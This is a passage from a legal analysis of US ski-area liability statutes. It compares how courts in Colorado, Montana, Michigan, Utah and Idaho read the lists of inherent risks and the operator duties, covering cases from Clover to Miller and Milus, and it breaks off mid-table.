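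In *Waschle et al v. Winter Sports, Inc. et al* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana applied the older text. The resort argued that a tree well was an existing or changing snow condition. The judge found the phrase ambiguous, since its examples are types of snow and a tree well is more like an absence of snow. He concluded from the amendment that the old list had not covered tree wells. Montana courts presume that a legislature means to change the law when it amends a statute, and the bill's sponsor had told a committee that the new words referred to tree wells.

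The resort also argued that Waschle must have been skiing beyond his ability, a risk on the list, because he fell. The judge replied that by this logic an Olympic skier who falls has exceeded her ability, even if she has just completed a faster run on the same course without a mistake. He left the question to a jury. If he had accepted the argument, that one item would have covered almost any hazard that makes people fall, even if the list does not name it.

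*Waschle* and *Fleury* came six months apart and gave nearly identical words different scopes. A judge could reconcile them on the ground that moving snow is still snow. The two courts also worked from different legal backgrounds, since Montana's statutes preserve a duty of reasonable care and its constitution does not allow a statute to excuse a resort's negligence. The Montana judge thought his reading of the old text disputable enough to permit an immediate appeal. The family and the resort settled in 2016 on confidential terms, with the resort denying responsibility, according to the Associated Press's *Whitefish Mountain Resort settles lawsuit over skier's death* (2016).

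The amendment protects Montana's resorts against later claims, but it also gave the Waschle family their best argument that the old list did not cover tree wells. A legislature that wants to avoid this can state that it is only clarifying the law, though a court need not accept that.

The position in each state depends on where the accident happened and, in Montana, when.

| Statute | Avalanche on an open, groomed trail | Avalanche on an open, designated but ungroomed run | Tree well |
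|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, after *Fleury* | Accepted | Accepted | Not decided in *Fleury* |
| Idaho, since 2014 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Montana, before the 2015 change | Not accepted | Not accepted | Not accepted, according to *Waschle* |
| Montana, since the 2015 change | Not accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

### A timing shack on an open list

Michigan's courts have not found these disputes easy, even though the state's list of risks is open. Under Michigan's statute, skiers accept the dangers that inhere in the sport "insofar as the dangers are obvious and necessary", which is Cardozo's formula from the amusement park case. Those dangers "include, but are not limited to" variations in terrain, snow and ice conditions, rocks, trees, and collisions with lift towers, other skiers, and properly marked or plainly visible snow-making and grooming equipment.

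In January 1999 Robert Anderson, a member of his high school ski team, was racing giant slalom at Pine Knob. After the last gate of his second run he caught an edge, lost his balance, and hit the shack that housed the timing equipment. He broke several bones and teeth. The list of accepted risks did not include timing shacks, but the list was not exhaustive, so the omission could not settle whether he had accepted the risk.

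In *Robert R Anderson v Pine Knob Ski Resort Inc* (2003), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against Anderson by four votes to three. The majority applied *ejusdem generis*, looking for what the listed examples have in common, and decided that they are all inherent in skiing. Racing requires timing, the timing equipment needs shelter from the weather, and everyone agreed that the shack housing it was obvious. The majority therefore held that the shack was a hazard of the same sort as a lift tower or a snow-making machine, and that Anderson had accepted it.

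This use of the canon is close to circular. The court had to decide whether the shack was a danger inherent in skiing, and knowing that the listed dangers are inherent in skiing does little to answer that. It needed a more specific common feature, and the choice of feature could decide the case. If the examples are equipment that a ski area uses, the shack qualifies. Justice Weaver, dissenting, relied on a narrower feature. Lift towers have to stand where the lift runs, and snow-making machines have to go where the snow is needed, but this shack was portable and stood eight to twenty feet from the finish line by choice.

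The dissenters also disagreed with the majority about what had to be necessary. The majority required only that timing equipment need some protection. Justice Cavanagh read the statute to require that the danger of collision be necessary. Pine Knob's general manager had admitted that the shack could go anywhere and that he had seen other resorts put theirs at the top of the hill. Pine Knob moved its shack after the accident. A jury could conclude from this that the shack did not need to be where racers might hit it.

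The majority objected that the answer to the dissenters' question would always be yes, since any skier would have missed the shack if it had been somewhere else. It also feared losing the certainty that the legislature had wanted. If juries could ask whether a smaller or softer shelter would have been enough, the operator would face the same inquiry as if there were no statute. This loss of certainty is a real drawback of the dissenters' approach. The first objection is less convincing, because a race organiser can ask where the shack needs to stand before anyone is hurt.

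Later Michigan cases continued in the majority's direction. In an order, the Michigan Supreme Court (2006) applied the statute to a snowboard rail, a metal feature that riders slide along. It reversed a lower court's holding that snowboarders accept the danger of rails but ordinary skiers do not, and rejected the idea that different skiers accept different dangers. Recreation Law's *Michigan appellate court supports dismissal of a case* describes a case in which a Michigan appeals court held that a jump in a terrain park was a "variation of terrain", a risk on the list. The court stretched this named risk to cover the jump even though the list was open to unnamed risks.

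Colorado's list would have covered Anderson's accident more easily than Michigan's did, because it includes impact with "other man-made structures", a category that covers shacks. A closed list of broad items can thus protect an operator better than an open list with conditions attached.

### What is left when no item fits

Winter Park and Pine Knob did get something they wanted from the lists, a decision by a judge. Once the Colorado courts had classified an avalanche as a snow condition, it no longer mattered what Winter Park had known about Trestle Trees. In Michigan, the general manager's admissions became irrelevant in the same way. The parties argued about the meaning of a phrase instead of what the operator did, but the argument was still long and expensive. Fleury's case took more than four years from the avalanche to the final ruling.

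Whether a list is open or closed matters only when a danger fits no item on it. Suppose a camera drone loses power while filming a race and falls on a skier. The nearest item in Colorado's list is "other man-made structures", but a drone has little in common with lift towers, signs and fences. If that item does not cover the drone, the case depends on whether the list is open or closed, which the Colorado Supreme Court did not decide. Márquez read the list as closed, which would let the skier sue but require proof of negligence. If the list is open, a judge must decide whether falling drones are "part of the sport of skiing". A Michigan judge would ask whether the danger was inherent, obvious and necessary, much as Cardozo did with the Flopper.

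## Listed risks the operator could have prevented

An injured skier may have a claim even when the danger is on the list. Suppose a Utah resort piles rocks for later landscaping on a beginners' run, where skiers cannot see them from above, and a skier hits the pile. Rocks are on Utah's list of inherent risks, but the resort could easily have put them somewhere else. Judges disagree about whether the skier has accepted this danger.

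The disagreement comes from how legislatures write these definitions. Utah's begins with dangers that are "an integral part of the sport" of skiing and then gives a list. On a *categorical* reading, the legislature has decided that everything on the list is integral, so a court only has to ask whether a listed danger, such as rocks, caused the injury. On a *limiting* reading, the opening phrase also applies to each item, so the court has to ask whether these rocks, in that place, were an integral part of skiing. The resort's carelessness matters only on the limiting reading, where it may decide the case.

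### The blind jump at Snowbird

On 5 December 1985 Chris Zulliger, a chef at the Snowbird resort in Utah, was skiing down the mountain to begin his shift. He jumped off a crest at the side of an intermediate run, as he had many times before. The ground drops so steeply there that skiers above the crest can't see anyone below it. Zulliger hit Margaret Clover, who had just joined the run below the crest, in the head and injured her severely.

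Snowbird knew about the jump. A sign told skiers to go slowly, and the ski patrol often told people not to jump there. Clover settled with Zulliger and also sued the resort, partly for negligently designing and maintaining the run. The trial judge dismissed that claim because Utah's list includes collisions with other skiers and variations in steepness.

The Utah Supreme Court revived the claim in *Clover v. Snowbird Ski Resort* (1991) and adopted the limiting reading, under which a listed danger protects the operator only to the extent that, "under the facts of each case", the danger is integral to skiing. The opinion is included in Utah State Courts' *Agenda Advisory Committee on Model Civil Jury Instructions* (2012).

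The court relied partly on the list being expressly open-ended. This argument is weak, because an open-ended list leaves room for unnamed dangers but gives no reason to exclude named ones. The court's better argument was that Snowbird's reading would produce arbitrary results. If a resort's negligence made a skier fall, she could sue if she hit nothing on the list, but not if she happened to hit a listed object, such as a stump, on the way down.

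The court also considered the Act's stated purpose, which was to "clarify the law". In 1979 the leading case was still *Wright*, the Vermont stump case. The court concluded that the legislature wanted to keep the rule in *Wright* from being weakened, not to abolish negligence claims.

They then sorted inherent risks into two classes. The first is dangers that skiers *wish to confront*, such as steep grades, powder and mogul runs. A resort need not remove these, even if it easily could. The second is hazards that nobody wants but that reasonable care cannot remove, such as a sudden change in the snow. If nobody wants a hazard and the resort could have removed it with reasonable care, it is not an inherent risk, even if it is on the list.

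The court did not consider a blind jump that lands where other skiers join the trail an essential characteristic of an intermediate run. So Clover could recover if she proved that Snowbird could have prevented the accident through ordinary care.

The test protects operators against claims about the dangers that skiers want, but it adds almost no protection against claims about unwanted hazards. If reasonable care could not have removed a hazard, the resort was not negligent in leaving it, and it would generally win without any statute. On this reading, the list does little for the operator beyond setting out what to put on its warning signs, and the court did say that the list was relevant because it gave skiers notice.

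### Explaining the test to a jury

Twenty years later, Tim Shea of the courts' administrative office wrote a memo to a committee that was trying to turn *Clover* into standard jury instructions. He found the court's examples awkward because most beginners do not want steep grades, powder or moguls, while many better skiers want to ski among trees and rocks, though no skier wants to hit them.

Shea suggested leaving out the examples and asking, in essence, whether the plaintiff had wanted to confront the risk. That test would be easier to explain, but the operator's liability would then depend on the injured person's tastes. The California Supreme Court rejected a test of that kind in *Knight*.

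Utah law also did not settle who had to prove whether a risk was inherent, so Shea drafted two alternative instructions. The first required the skier to prove that he did not want the risk and that the resort could have removed it with reasonable care. The second required the resort to prove that he wanted the risk or that reasonable care could not have removed it. If the skier did not want the risk, and the evidence on whether reasonable care could have removed it was evenly balanced, the Act would bar his claim under the first instruction but let it go ahead under the second.

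### Machine-made snow at The Canyons

In *Clover* the court interpreted the original list, which gave no examples for its entry "snow or ice conditions". In 2006 the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 135* added nine examples to that entry, ending with "machine-made snow". If more precise drafting could make a listed risk conclusive, one might have expected this amendment to do so for machine-made snow.

On 15 January 2010 Levi Rutherford, a ten-year-old who regularly skied expert runs, went to The Canyons resort for ski team practice. His coaches sent him on a warm-up run while they set up gates on a trail called Retreat. Snow-making machines were running there, and visibility was poor. The coaches had not asked the resort to turn the machines off, because resort staff usually did so once they saw the team on the run.

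Signs at the top warned of "snowmaking in progress". Levi skied straight down in a tuck. Near the bottom he hit a mound of sticky, wet, machine-made snow about a foot high, crashed, and suffered a brain injury. According to the 2014 appeal opinion in *Rutherford v. Talisker Canyons Finance* (vLex), his family alleged that the machine was faulty and that the resort had not monitored the snowmaking properly. They also said the resort could have marked the mound or closed the trail.

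The resort argued that the Act barred the claim because machine-made snow was on the list. Himonas (2019), writing for four of the Utah Supreme Court's five justices in *Rutherford v. Talisker*, rejected this argument. He reasoned that if every listed risk were automatically inherent, the words "integral part of the sport of skiing" would have no effect. He also thought it very unlikely that a legislature had abolished negligence claims over listed risks in an Act that never mentions negligence. The court also refused to enforce a release that Levi's father had signed.

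The majority relied heavily on hypothetical cases, including the pile of landscaping rocks, a lift tower the resort had deliberately camouflaged, and a twenty-yard bare patch across a groomed run. Each fits the words of the list, but the majority thought it absurd to treat a skier as having accepted any of them.

The court was also reluctant to abandon *Clover*, a 28-year-old precedent. The legislature had amended the definition in 1993 and 2006 without overturning *Clover*. The sponsor of the 2006 bill, Senator Lyle Hillyard, had said there was no intention "to exempt the negligence of the ski resort". Neither the resort nor the trade group Ski Utah knew of any attempt by the industry to have *Clover* changed.

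The majority defended *Clover* but then replaced its test. Under the new test, a risk is inherent if a skier would *reasonably expect to encounter* it while skiing. A listed risk is inherent only in a form that a skier could reasonably expect to encounter, so an ordinary lift tower counts but a camouflaged one does not. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether a skier would reasonably expect the wet, sticky snow that Levi hit.

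### Lee's answer

Associate Chief Justice Lee would have overruled *Clover*. He read the definition to mean that the legislature decided the listed dangers were integral when it listed them, and that the phrase "integral part" governs dangers it did not list. This gives both parts of the definition a purpose, which answers the majority's complaint about redundant words. The majority's account of the list is harder to accept, because it treats the list mainly as a guide to what warning signs should contain and how to interpret unlisted risks. Lee pointed out that a warning sign is of little use if a court may later decide that the skier never accepted the dangers on it.

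Lee also relied on a part of the purpose section that the majority played down, which says the legislature wanted to clarify the law and "to establish as a matter of law that certain risks are inherent". A test that needs evidence about each accident cannot easily settle those risks as a matter of law. Lee also pointed to the Act's bar on "any claim" for injury from an inherent risk, which he called an "elephanthole" because it is broader than a reference to negligence would have been.

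Lee thought judges could deal with the strange cases one at a time. A camouflaged tower might not be a "lift tower" in the ordinary sense, and a heap of rocks awaiting a landscaper might not be a *natural* surface condition. The bare patch is harder because, as he conceded, a bare spot of any size still counts as one. A court could rule for the skier only by finding that no rational legislator could have intended the literal result. Still, he was right that a few absurd applications do not justify changing the rule for ordinary cases.

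The Act also requires that the injury *result from* an inherent risk, which leaves a court some discretion even under the categorical reading. If a lift cable snaps and throws a passenger into a tower, a judge can attribute the injury to the cable rather than the tower. This partly addresses the concern in *Clover* that a case might depend on what the skier hit while falling. It does not help a skier who runs into the landscaping rocks.

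Lee has the stronger argument about the wording. The majority's best argument was the age of the precedent, but it weakened that argument by rewriting the test. Hillyard's remark is also weaker evidence than the majority thought, because his example of negligence, an employee running somebody over with a trail groomer, is not on the list, and because one senator cannot speak for a legislature.

Himonas said that the resort had produced no evidence of confusion in the lower courts. But according to the Utah State Courts' minutes of the jury-instruction committee's December 2011 meeting, two lawyers reported that some trial judges had given juries an instruction based on *Clover* and others had not. Himonas belonged to the committee but missed that meeting. The lawyers' evidence is anecdotal, but so is the majority's inference that the test must work because few cases reached the appeal courts.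 Lee suggested that the parties may instead have settled because they could not predict the result.

### What skiers expect and what resorts can prevent

Himonas thought the new test would produce the same results as the old one, because hazards that reasonable care cannot remove are "largely synonymous" with those that skiers expect. But skiers can also expect hazards that reasonable care could remove. If every resort in the state leaves stumps on its trails when it could cheaply grind them down, skiers will expect stumps. *Clover* would hold the resorts liable for a hazard that nobody wants and that they could have removed, while the 2019 test, read literally, would excuse them because skiers expect it.

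| Hazard | Categorical reading | *Clover* test (1991) | *Rutherford* test (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moguls on an expert run | Accepted | Accepted, because skiers want them | Accepted |
| Lift tower in an ordinary position | Accepted | Accepted, if reasonable care could not remove the danger | Accepted |
| Landscaping rocks piled in a blind spot | Accepted, unless "rocks" means only natural ones | Not accepted | Not accepted |
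| Stumps that every resort leaves, though removal is cheap | Accepted | Not accepted | Accepted, if skiers reasonably expect them |

The court could avoid the result for stumps by holding that a skier may reasonably expect resorts to take reasonable care, but the test would then amount to a negligence test. Lee made a similar point using the example of a badly placed lift tower. The injured skier will always argue that nobody expects a negligently placed tower, and both sides will then call experts on where towers should go.

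Levi's case could go either way. Someone who has passed a sign about snowmaking might well expect piles of new snow near the machines. But his family could argue that such a sign does not lead anybody to expect sticky mounds from a malfunctioning machine.

### Colorado drops a word

Colorado's definition once opened with the same phrase as Utah's. In *Graven v. Vail Associates* (1995), the Colorado Supreme Court held that the words "integral part of the sport of skiing" limit the list of dangers. Himonas pointed out that this was close to what Utah's court had decided in *Clover*.

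A federal judge in Colorado took the opposite view two years later in *Glover v. Vail Corp*. A skier had sued the resort over a collision with another skier, and the judge dismissed the claim because such collisions were on the list. He called the *Clover* approach "flawed" and thought it turned the legislature's list into "mere suggestions". Lee found this persuasive. Himonas replied that a federal court's reading of a Colorado statute could not outweigh the Colorado Supreme Court's own, which is right for the statute's old wording.

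But the wording has changed. Colorado's legislature revised the definition in 2004, the year it added extreme terrain.

| | Opening phrase in Colorado's definition |
|---|---|
| As the court read it in *Graven* | "integral part of the sport of skiing" |
| After the revision | "part of the sport of skiing" |

The removal of "integral" could matter a good deal. An *integral* danger is one the sport cannot do without, and a danger can be *part* of skiing without meeting that test. A snowmaking hydrant at the edge of a trail, for example, is hardly essential to skiing, but it is an ordinary part of skiing at a modern resort. If a court presumes that the amendment changed the law, as the judge did in the Montana tree-well case, *Graven* is a less reliable guide to the current text than to the old one.

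The amendment left some limit in place, because a danger must still be part of the sport, and a judge could say that camouflaged towers are not. In *Fleury*, though, the Colorado Supreme Court treated the list as decisive once it had classed the avalanche as a snow condition. Colorado's definition also excludes negligence, but only when the operator breaches specified safety requirements. Because the legislature wrote such a narrow exclusion, it probably did not expect judges to add a broad one.

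By 2024, Utah's legislature had removed the words "but not limited to", which introduced the list when the court quoted it in 2019, but it had kept the disputed phrase "integral part" and still listed machine-made snow. By the majority's reasoning, keeping the phrase is further evidence that legislators accept the limiting reading. Lee would presumably answer, as he did about the earlier amendments, that legislators leave words unchanged for many reasons.

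### Whether a state may bar the claims at all

A statute that does excuse an operator's negligence may conflict with the state's constitution. In *Brewer v. Ski-Lift, Inc.* (1988), which Lee described in his dissent, the Montana Supreme Court read Montana's statute as barring a skier's claim even if the operator's negligent or intentional conduct had caused the injury. The court held that the statute was overbroad and unconstitutional.

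The Montana legislature then wrote a new act that kept a list of inherent risks but also gave operators duties, including a duty of reasonable care. In *Kopeikin v. Moonlight Basin Management* (2013), a federal court in Montana applied the act to a claim that a resort had negligently designed or maintained a cat track, a road across the slopes for grooming vehicles. The resort asked the court to dismiss the claim because the danger was on the list. The court refused, holding that it had to read the list together with the duty of reasonable care. It thought that looking only at the object the skier hit would produce arbitrary results.

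Montana's definition referred to dangers that are "part of the sport of skiing", without the word "integral", so dropping that word does not by itself make a list conclusive. But the *Kopeikin* court had an express duty of care to rely on and was trying to avoid another constitutional problem. Its reasoning does not apply well to Colorado, where the legislature chose a narrower exclusion.

The New Hampshire Supreme Court upheld that state's ski statute in 1996 against a claim that it denied injured people a remedy. It read the statute as covering only dangers inherent in skiing, not the operator's own negligence. Montana's court read its state's old statute more broadly and struck it down, so the interpretation affects whether a statute survives.

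The *Rutherford* majority also based its limiting reading on the Utah constitution's guarantee of a remedy for injuries. Under Utah's test, the legislature may abolish a claim without providing an adequate substitute only to attack a clear social or economic evil, and only by means that are not arbitrary or unreasonable. A resort would point to the legislature's findings about insurance premiums. A skier might answer that affordable insurance does not require immunity for leaving rocks in a blind spot. The majority did not decide the question, and Lee would have left it for the trial court, where the parties could argue it properly.

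### Certainty and care

The categorical reading serves the insurer better because a judge can dismiss many claims by comparing the complaint with the list, before anyone pays an expert witness. But the resort no longer faces the prospect of paying for injuries from a listed hazard, so it loses its legal reason to remove one. It may still move the landscaping rocks because it cares about its customers or its reputation.

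Under the limiting reading, the resort still has that reason, but courts must again decide case by case. When the Utah Supreme Court returned Levi's case to the trial judge in June 2019, more than nine years after the crash, nobody had finally decided whether he had accepted the risk of that snow. Lee also wanted to send the case back, so that the parties could argue about whether the mound fell within the ordinary meaning of the list. But his approach would have focused them on a phrase such as "machine-made snow", and the resort's conduct would have mattered much less.

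In an earlier case about releases, the Utah court described the Act as a bargain. According to ABA Journal's *Injured Utah Skiers Can Sue, Despite Waivers*, the majority said that operators would be spared liability for inherent risks so that they could keep insuring themselves against other risks, including their own negligence. This fits the limiting reading, but it assumes that insurers can tell in advance which risks are inherent. Himonas said there could be "no doubt" that resorts had invested in safety because of *Clover*, while Lee thought the test too vague for anyone to rely on. Neither gave figures for accidents, premiums or settlements.

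The choice of reading matters only for listed hazards that skiers do not want and that reasonable care would remove. Either reading bars claims over moguls, or over a rock that nobody could have found. A legislature could settle the question by barring claims over a listed danger "whether or not the operator could have prevented it". Utah's immunity clause, as it appears in Counsel Stack's *Utah § 78B-4-403*, has no such wording.

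## Operator duties that limit the immunity

Colorado's and Idaho's ski statutes list the operator's duties as well as the risks the skier accepts. Colorado's duties include the signs, markings and padding already described. Idaho lists nine specific duties, including providing a qualified ski patrol and posting a notice at the top of a trail during snowmaking. Many of these duties require the operator only to warn skiers about a danger, not to remove it.

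A legislature can avoid the dispute that divided Utah's judges by listing the operator's duties. These duties can make the operator liable for particular failures without making it liable for every careless decision about a listed hazard. Courts in Colorado and Idaho have recently considered how definite the duties must be, and whether an operator can escape them through a release or the list of accepted risks.

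### An unmarked hydrant

In Colorado, breaching one of these duties is negligence per se, so an injured skier doesn't have to prove carelessness separately. But the Colorado Supreme Court explained in *Miller v. Crested Butte, LLC* (2024) that she must still show that the violation caused her injury, that the rule was meant to prevent that type of injury, and that she belongs to the group it was meant to protect. For example, a plumber who trips over a snowmaking hydrant probably can't rely on a rule written for skiers.

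Suppose a skier in Colorado comes over a rise at 20 miles an hour and sees an unmarked, unpadded hydrant 40 feet ahead. She hits it and breaks her thigh.

Hitting a hydrant is a listed danger, but the operator breached its duty to mark and pad hydrants that skiers cannot readily see from 100 feet. The Act's immunity does not cover negligence, including this breach, so the injured skier can sue.

She may still lose on causation. At 20 miles an hour, or about 29 feet a second, she had roughly 1.4 seconds to react. A marker visible from 100 feet would have given her 3.4 seconds. She has to persuade a jury that the extra two seconds would have let her turn away, or that padding would have saved her leg. The resort will reply that nobody should ski over a blind rise at that speed, and the jury can reduce her damages if it agrees in part.

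If the hydrant had been readily visible from 110 feet, the operator would have had no duty to mark or pad it, and she would have had no claim under this provision even if padding was cheap. The cutoff is arbitrary at the margin, as any fixed distance is, but a resort employee can check compliance before the season starts by walking uphill with a tape measure.

### The chairlift at Crested Butte

Lift duties are harder to reduce to a measurement, because passenger safety depends largely on people paying attention. Colorado leaves the details to its Passenger Tramway Safety Board, which has adopted a technical standard from the American National Standards Institute, a private organization. According to The Colorado Sun, the institute developed its lift rules with the National Ski Areas Association, the operators' trade group.

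In November 2021, Michael Miller bought three-day ski passes online for himself and his daughter Annie. To complete the purchase, he had to agree to a release on behalf of them both. It covered employees' negligence, breaches of statutory duty, and "misloading, entanglements, or falls from ski lifts". The passes carried a second, similar release.

On 16 March 2022 Annie, who was 16, failed to get properly seated on a chairlift at Crested Butte. She grabbed the chair, and her father, who was already seated, grabbed her. He, another passenger and people in the queue shouted for someone to stop the lift, but it kept going. When neither could hold on any longer, she fell about thirty feet and landed on her back, which left her quadriplegic. Her father alleged that no attendant was at the loading line to slow or stop the lift. Because the resort had asked the trial judge to dismiss claims before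 trial, the courts had to assume that this was true.

Miller sued on his daughter's behalf and made three claims:

- The resort had breached the high common-law duty of care that a lift operator owes its passengers.
- It had committed negligence per se by violating the Ski Safety Act, the state's lift statute and the board's rules.
- It had been grossly negligent, which means much more careless than ordinary negligence.

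The trial judge dismissed the first two claims and let the third continue. In May 2024 the Colorado Supreme Court voted 5–2 to restore the negligence per se claim. All seven justices agreed that the releases barred the common-law claim.

### Whether the attendant's duty was definite enough

The rule requires lift attendants to monitor passengers and to observe, advise and assist them as they get on and off. If anything unusual happens, attendants must respond by "choosing an appropriate action", such as assisting the passenger, slowing the lift, stopping it, or continuing to run it while watching.

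The resort argued that a rule with so many options requires nothing in particular. Justice Gabriel, writing for the majority, answered that this reading would make the rule virtually meaningless. He thought the rule described the kinds of action expected of an attendant without listing every one, and so required more than reasonable care in general.

Justice Márquez, joined by Justice Hart, disagreed because negligence per se depends on a rule that requires or prohibits a particular act, and this one lets the attendant choose what to do. The same standard provides that all lift personnel "shall use reasonable care while performing their duties". To decide whether an attendant chose an appropriate action, a jury would have to ask what a reasonable attendant would have done, which is the question in any negligence case.

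She is right about the choice of action. Nobody can tell from the rule alone whether an attendant who kept the lift running violated it. But the duty to monitor passengers is more definite, and Miller alleged that nobody was at the loading line. An attendant who never saw Annie hanging from the chair could not have decided to keep the lift running in response.

### Why the release failed

Before this ruling, a Colorado resort had good reason to expect courts to enforce its release. *Colorado Ski Law in the 21st Century Part 2* describes an earlier case in which a trial judge enforced the Loveland ski area's releases. The judge followed a federal appeals court, which had held that a release does not violate Colorado's public policy merely because it protects the operator more than the statute does.

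Gabriel gave several reasons for treating statutory duties differently. The court had long held that private parties cannot contract out of statutory requirements. The Ski Safety Act also provides that it prevails over any inconsistent law, including the law that otherwise lets operators use releases. The resort relied on a later statute that lets parents waive a child's future negligence claims, but Gabriel doubted that the legislature would have let ski areas override a long-standing scheme of duties without mentioning it.

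Márquez thought that negligence per se was simply negligence proved in a different way. Under the Ski Safety Act, a violation is "negligence", and the later statute lets parents release claims for "negligence". That statute makes exceptions for wilful, reckless and grossly negligent conduct, but none for breaches of statutory duty. She also pointed out that the precedents Gabriel cited concerned an insurance policy and unemployment compensation.

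Márquez has the better argument on the wording of the parental statute, but the effect of her reading on the Act favours the majority. Every Colorado ski area puts a release in its passes, so if releases covered these duties, almost no skier could sue over a breach unless it was grossly negligent or worse. The resort replied that regulators could still impose sanctions. That would give operators some reason to comply, but the legislature had also chosen to keep them liable to the injured person. The Denver Gazette's *Colorado Supreme Court allows certain negligence claims for ski lift injuries* (2024) reports that at oral argument Justice Samour saw something wrong with letting the industry thank the legislature for its standards and add, "we'll just make people waive and be done with it".

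Márquez also dissented in the avalanche case, where she would have let the widow sue. Her two dissents are more consistent than their results suggest. In both she objected that the majority had departed from what the legislature wrote, which helped the resort in the avalanche case and hurt the resort in the other.

The court did enforce the release against the common-law claim. Colorado courts consider four things before enforcing a release, including whether the parties entered into it fairly and whether its language was clear. Miller argued that no experienced skier would have expected the release to cover what happened. The court answered that it mentioned falls from lifts and employees' negligence, and did not have to describe the exact accident. The court also noted that skiing is recreation rather than an essential service, so the resort had no unfair bargaining advantage over a customer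 who could decline to ski.

The release thus barred one claim arising from the fall but not the other. A passenger who has signed a release must now show that the resort broke a specific duty, or prove gross negligence. The majority's reasoning should also help the skier who hits the unmarked hydrant, because her claim rests on a requirement of the same Act.

### How $21.1 million became $12.4 million

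The case went back for trial in 2025. After nine days of argument and a day of deliberation, a jury of six rejected the claim of gross negligence but found that the resort had caused Annie's injuries by violating the lift standards. One of her lawyers told The Colorado Sun that this was the first verdict against a ski resort for negligence per se under those standards. He also said the chair had travelled 243 feet before it stopped. Vail Resorts, which owns Crested Butte, called the decision inconsistent with Colorado law.

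The jury set Annie's losses at $21.1 million but did not hold the resort wholly responsible, which reduced the award by 25 per cent. Colorado law also capped her noneconomic losses at $690,000.

| Type of loss | Jury's figure | After the cap | After the 25% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noneconomic | $5.275 million | $0.69 million | $0.52 million |
| Physical impairment | $5.275 million | $5.275 million | $3.96 million |
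| Future economic | $10.55 million | $10.55 million | $7.91 million |
| Total | $21.1 million | $16.515 million | $12.39 million |

The Colorado Sun describes the reduction for fault first, which takes the award to $15.8 million, and then the cap, but that order would leave about $12.6 million. The reported award of $12.4 million results only if the cap is applied before the reduction for fault. The cap and the reduction for fault together account for the whole difference, so the release did not reduce the award.

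The $690,000 cap comes from outside the Ski Safety Act, whose own caps do not apply to lift injuries. If Annie had suffered the same injuries by hitting an unmarked hydrant, she would have been subject to the Act's $1 million limit, with its narrow exception.

Outdoor businesses worried that *Miller* would raise insurance costs and force some of them to exclude children. Oregon's experience partly supports the insurance concern. Its highest court refused to enforce a ski area's release in 2014, large awards followed, and in June 2025 a major insurer said it would stop covering the state's resorts. But Colorado's court, unlike Oregon's, left releases in force against ordinary negligence claims. A Colorado resort can also reduce its exposure to liability by following lift rules that its trade body helped write.

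### Buying a new pass during a lawsuit

*Miller* concerned a release signed before the accident. According to Koo (2026), the Colorado Supreme Court decided *Litterer v. Vail Summit Resorts* on 21 September 2026, and the important release in that case came after the accident.

John Litterer was snowboarding at Breckenridge in December 2020 when he collided with a snowmobile driven by a resort employee. He said he saw it about a second before impact. CBS News reported that the resort's incident report listed the snowmobile's speed as 18 miles an hour, on a road with a limit of 25. Litterer sued in May 2022. That November he bought another pass for a family trip to the same resort and clicked through a release of all claims he "may now have", including claims arising from past events.

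The trial judge and the court of appeals held that Litterer had released his own claims, and the Colorado Supreme Court agreed, four to three. Gegan (2026), in *Colorado Court Makes Ruling in Case of Man Who Bought Epic Pass*, quotes Justice Berkenkotter's majority opinion, which held that Litterer had "unambiguously agreed" to give up his claims in return for access to the resorts. He could not avoid the agreement by saying he hadn't read it.

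Litterer's lawyer had argued that nobody can ever release a claim based on a statutory duty. But people settle such claims all the time, and a settlement releases a claim that already exists. "Under that theory, no party can settle a claim," Gabriel, who had written *Miller*, said at the hearing, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado justices skeptical of snowboarder's bid to revive injury lawsuit* (2026). Márquez, by then chief justice, worried that the proposed rule would affect releases far beyond skiing.

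According to Gegan, the ruling settles that a customer can give up an existing claim by clicking through the terms of a new pass. That does not imply that an operator can use a release to escape its statutory duties before anyone is hurt, and Gegan reports no such holding. The justices had agreed to consider whether the court of appeals should have applied *Miller* to Litterer's claim of negligence per se. But as the resort's lawyers, Hofmann and DeWulf (2025), stressed in their *Answer Brief*, that claim rested on Colorado's snowmobile statute, not on the Ski Safety Act or the lift statute. To help Litterer, the court would have had to extend *Miller* both to a different statute and to claims that had already arisen.

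Gabriel nevertheless dissented. He warned that the industry could now escape liability even for gross negligence, and for claims that injured people do not know they have, by burying broad language in a long online form. The wording Litterer accepted did cover claims he was unaware of. A passenger hurt by a careless lift attendant in February might buy next season's pass before speaking to a lawyer. Under *Miller*, the release she signed before the accident would not bar her claim, but on the majority's reasoning, buying the new pass could.

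Someone who settles a claim usually knows he is settling it and bargains over the price. Litterer at least had a pending lawsuit and lawyers he could have asked. The passenger in February may have neither, so Gabriel's objection is stronger in her case than in Litterer's.

### The padded snow gun at Sun Valley

On 30 November 2019 Stewart Milus was skiing at Sun Valley, Idaho, when he hit a snowmaking machine called Snow Gun 16 and died. The gun stood in the middle of a run that his family's expert described as a beginners' trail. It was wrapped in yellow padding and was not making snow at the time.

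Idaho requires operators to mark snowmaking equipment with "a visible sign or other warning implement" and to post a conspicuous notice at or near the top of an open trail when "snowmaking operations are being undertaken". Milus's widow, Laura, argued that Sun Valley had done neither properly. The trial judge dismissed her case because he thought the padding was enough and no notice was necessary with the gun off.

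He also relied on a 1990 opinion in which two Idaho justices said that operators need not meet *any* standard of care in carrying out their statutory duties. The justices were interpreting a badly written provision. Under it, apart from the listed duties, an operator has no duty to reduce the inherent risks of skiing, and anything it does to reduce those risks need not meet a standard of care. If that exemption also covers the listed duties, a resort could comply by putting a warning sign behind a tree.

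In *Milus v. Sun Valley Company* (2023), the Idaho Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading. It held that operators must perform the listed duties as an ordinarily prudent person would, and that the exemption covers only precautions they take voluntarily. This distinction makes sense because a resort may be more willing to try an extra precaution if it cannot be sued for doing it imperfectly, but the same leniency would make a required precaution nearly worthless.

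The court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether the yellow padding was an adequate warning and whether Sun Valley had posted the notice in the right place. The industry reacted much as it had to the Vermont verdict in the 1970s. *Idaho Supreme Court Reverses Course in Sun Valley Liability Case*, an article in the mountain resort trade magazine SAM, reports that ski areas, insurers and lawmakers feared higher premiums and the closure of small ski areas. While the case was pending, SAM reported that the National Ski Areas Association had advised resorts to put up signs telling skiers that padding is a warning device.

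Sun Valley asked for a rehearing, and the court granted one, which is unusual. In June 2025, the court withdrew its earlier opinion and ruled for the resort in a substitute opinion, also called *Milus v. Sun Valley Company*.

| Question | December 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
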